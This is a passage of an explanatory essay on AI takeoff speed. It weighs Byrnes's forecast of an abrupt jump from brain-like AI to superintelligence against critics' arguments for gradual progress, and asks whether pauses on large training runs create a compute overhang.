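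Byrnes guesses that an AI built on the same principles could reach human level with the computing power of one gaming graphics card, including its training. Existing chips could then run an enormous number of copies. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field, would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes millions of person-years for the same stretch. Byrnes expects this stretch to last two calendar years at most.

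If such a powerful ingredient exists, one might expect somebody to have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in highly profitable technologies, but he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and Byrnes suggests that a proof might look elegant in hindsight. But an incomplete proof wins no prize, whereas a weaker version of a new kind of AI might well earn money, so the comparison assumes what is in dispute, that partial progress toward the ingredient would bring no reward.

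Byrnes also considers a reply in Christiano's style, that greater speed, more copies and larger size could all come before human-level AI and make up for earlier AI's weaknesses, so they wouldn't all remain unused until the end. He answers that smooth progress requires an obstacle that takes a long time to remove and that lets the new AI do impressive things while keeping it well short of superintelligence. He can't think of one. If researchers got stuck, he adds, they could draw on a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers about the brain. This would be a data overhang in which the researchers were the ones who hadn't yet used the data.

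One critic suggested that the obstacle would be efficiency, because the first version of the new AI might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. Companies could run this inefficient version in the huge data centres they already have and combine it with language models. The critic expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. On this view, a hardware overhang makes takeoff smoother because people can use a new idea while it is still crude.

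Another critic argued that evolution could only build the brain through small steps that were each useful, so researchers should also find useful partial versions. For example, the brain might contain 20 innovations, and an AI with only a few of them might be very expensive or no more capable than an unskilled person. But people who copy a finished design may not follow the order in which it evolved. A third commenter pointed out that someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the engine gradually from cruder ones.

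Byrnes replied that his prediction applies only once the new AI can do something impressive that language models can't. Before then it may improve gradually, but hardly anyone will notice or pay for it. Christiano expects people to adopt a new approach while it is still slightly worse than the old one, but they would have little reason to if good language models were already available.

The two sides also drew different lessons from Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of its training, a version of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, with less than a threefold increase in computing power. The first critic thinks this training run exaggerates the speed of progress, and estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing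 power if developers choose a suitable model for each amount. Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. The critic answered that by this analogy, language models would do a large share of human work before anything replaced them, whereas Byrnes pictures superintelligence arriving in a world much like today's.

Byrnes's forecast depends on his belief that language models will never become superintelligent, which he doesn't argue for in the essay. In a note from July 2026, he adds that the many gradual improvements in language models' algorithms are a poor guide to his brain-like AI because, insofar as they are real, they come from language models' dependence on data and computing power. That may be right, but the human brain shows only that an efficient design exists, not that a less efficient copy would be useless. Unless such a copy would be useless, people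 would probably start using the ingredient before it could run on a gaming card.

### Do pauses create an overhang?

A ban can leave capacity unused, just as a missing idea can. If a government banned larger training runs for five years, chips would keep improving. Suppose the computing power available for a given price doubles every two years. When the ban ended, companies could buy nearly six times as much for the same money, and AI might leap ahead. During the ban, developers would resemble evolution in Christiano's argument, because there would be easy improvements that nothing led them to make. Some people therefore oppose pauses as unsafe.

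AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, progress catches up to where it would have been, so a two-year pause is followed by a jump of two years' progress. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate and stays two years behind. The real outcome would presumably fall somewhere between the two. A rebound requires a government to lift the restriction suddenly or companies to evade it. A limit that rises a little every year would release the extra capacity gradually.

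Several things make a full rebound less likely. Companies learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and a pause would deny them that practice. Better AI also brings in revenue, investors and talented staff, and helps researchers work faster. A company that paused would lose some of these benefits, although it could still improve its algorithms with small experiments.

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for other technologies that had catch-up growth after an outside interruption, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and a car with a jet engine broke the record. Speeds rose very quickly for two years, came close to the old trend and then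 stalled again. But few people spent much money on the record, and a more valuable technology might have used jet engines sooner. A LessWrong discussion of the AI Impacts post produced only one other possible case, the United States navy between the world wars.

Governments seldom remove restrictions completely, which may be one reason for the lack of examples. In 1974, scientists in the United States halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. A ban can also drive away investors and students. Since AI companies buy so many of the most advanced chips, a long pause might also slow improvements in chips.

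Few of the technologies in the graphs had been interrupted from outside while an important input kept improving, so the graphs are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. Demand for chips might also stay high if a pause covered only the largest training runs, because companies would still need chips to run existing models. AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation.

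Even a rebound wouldn't necessarily make a pause harmful. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that delay is the direct effect of a pause and the rebound is only a secondary one. The pause would do net harm to safety research only if the rebound were so fast that researchers had made less progress on safety by the time AI reached a given level than they would have without the pause. That could happen if most useful safety research requires nearly superhuman models, but that claim needs separate support.

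A short pause would reveal little about whether AI progress rebounds afterwards. Even if the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, two weeks of growth is only about 5 per cent, and a rebound of that size would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between models. A pause of many months at one company could be more informative, but it could not show what happens when a whole field holds back unless the company's rivals stopped too.
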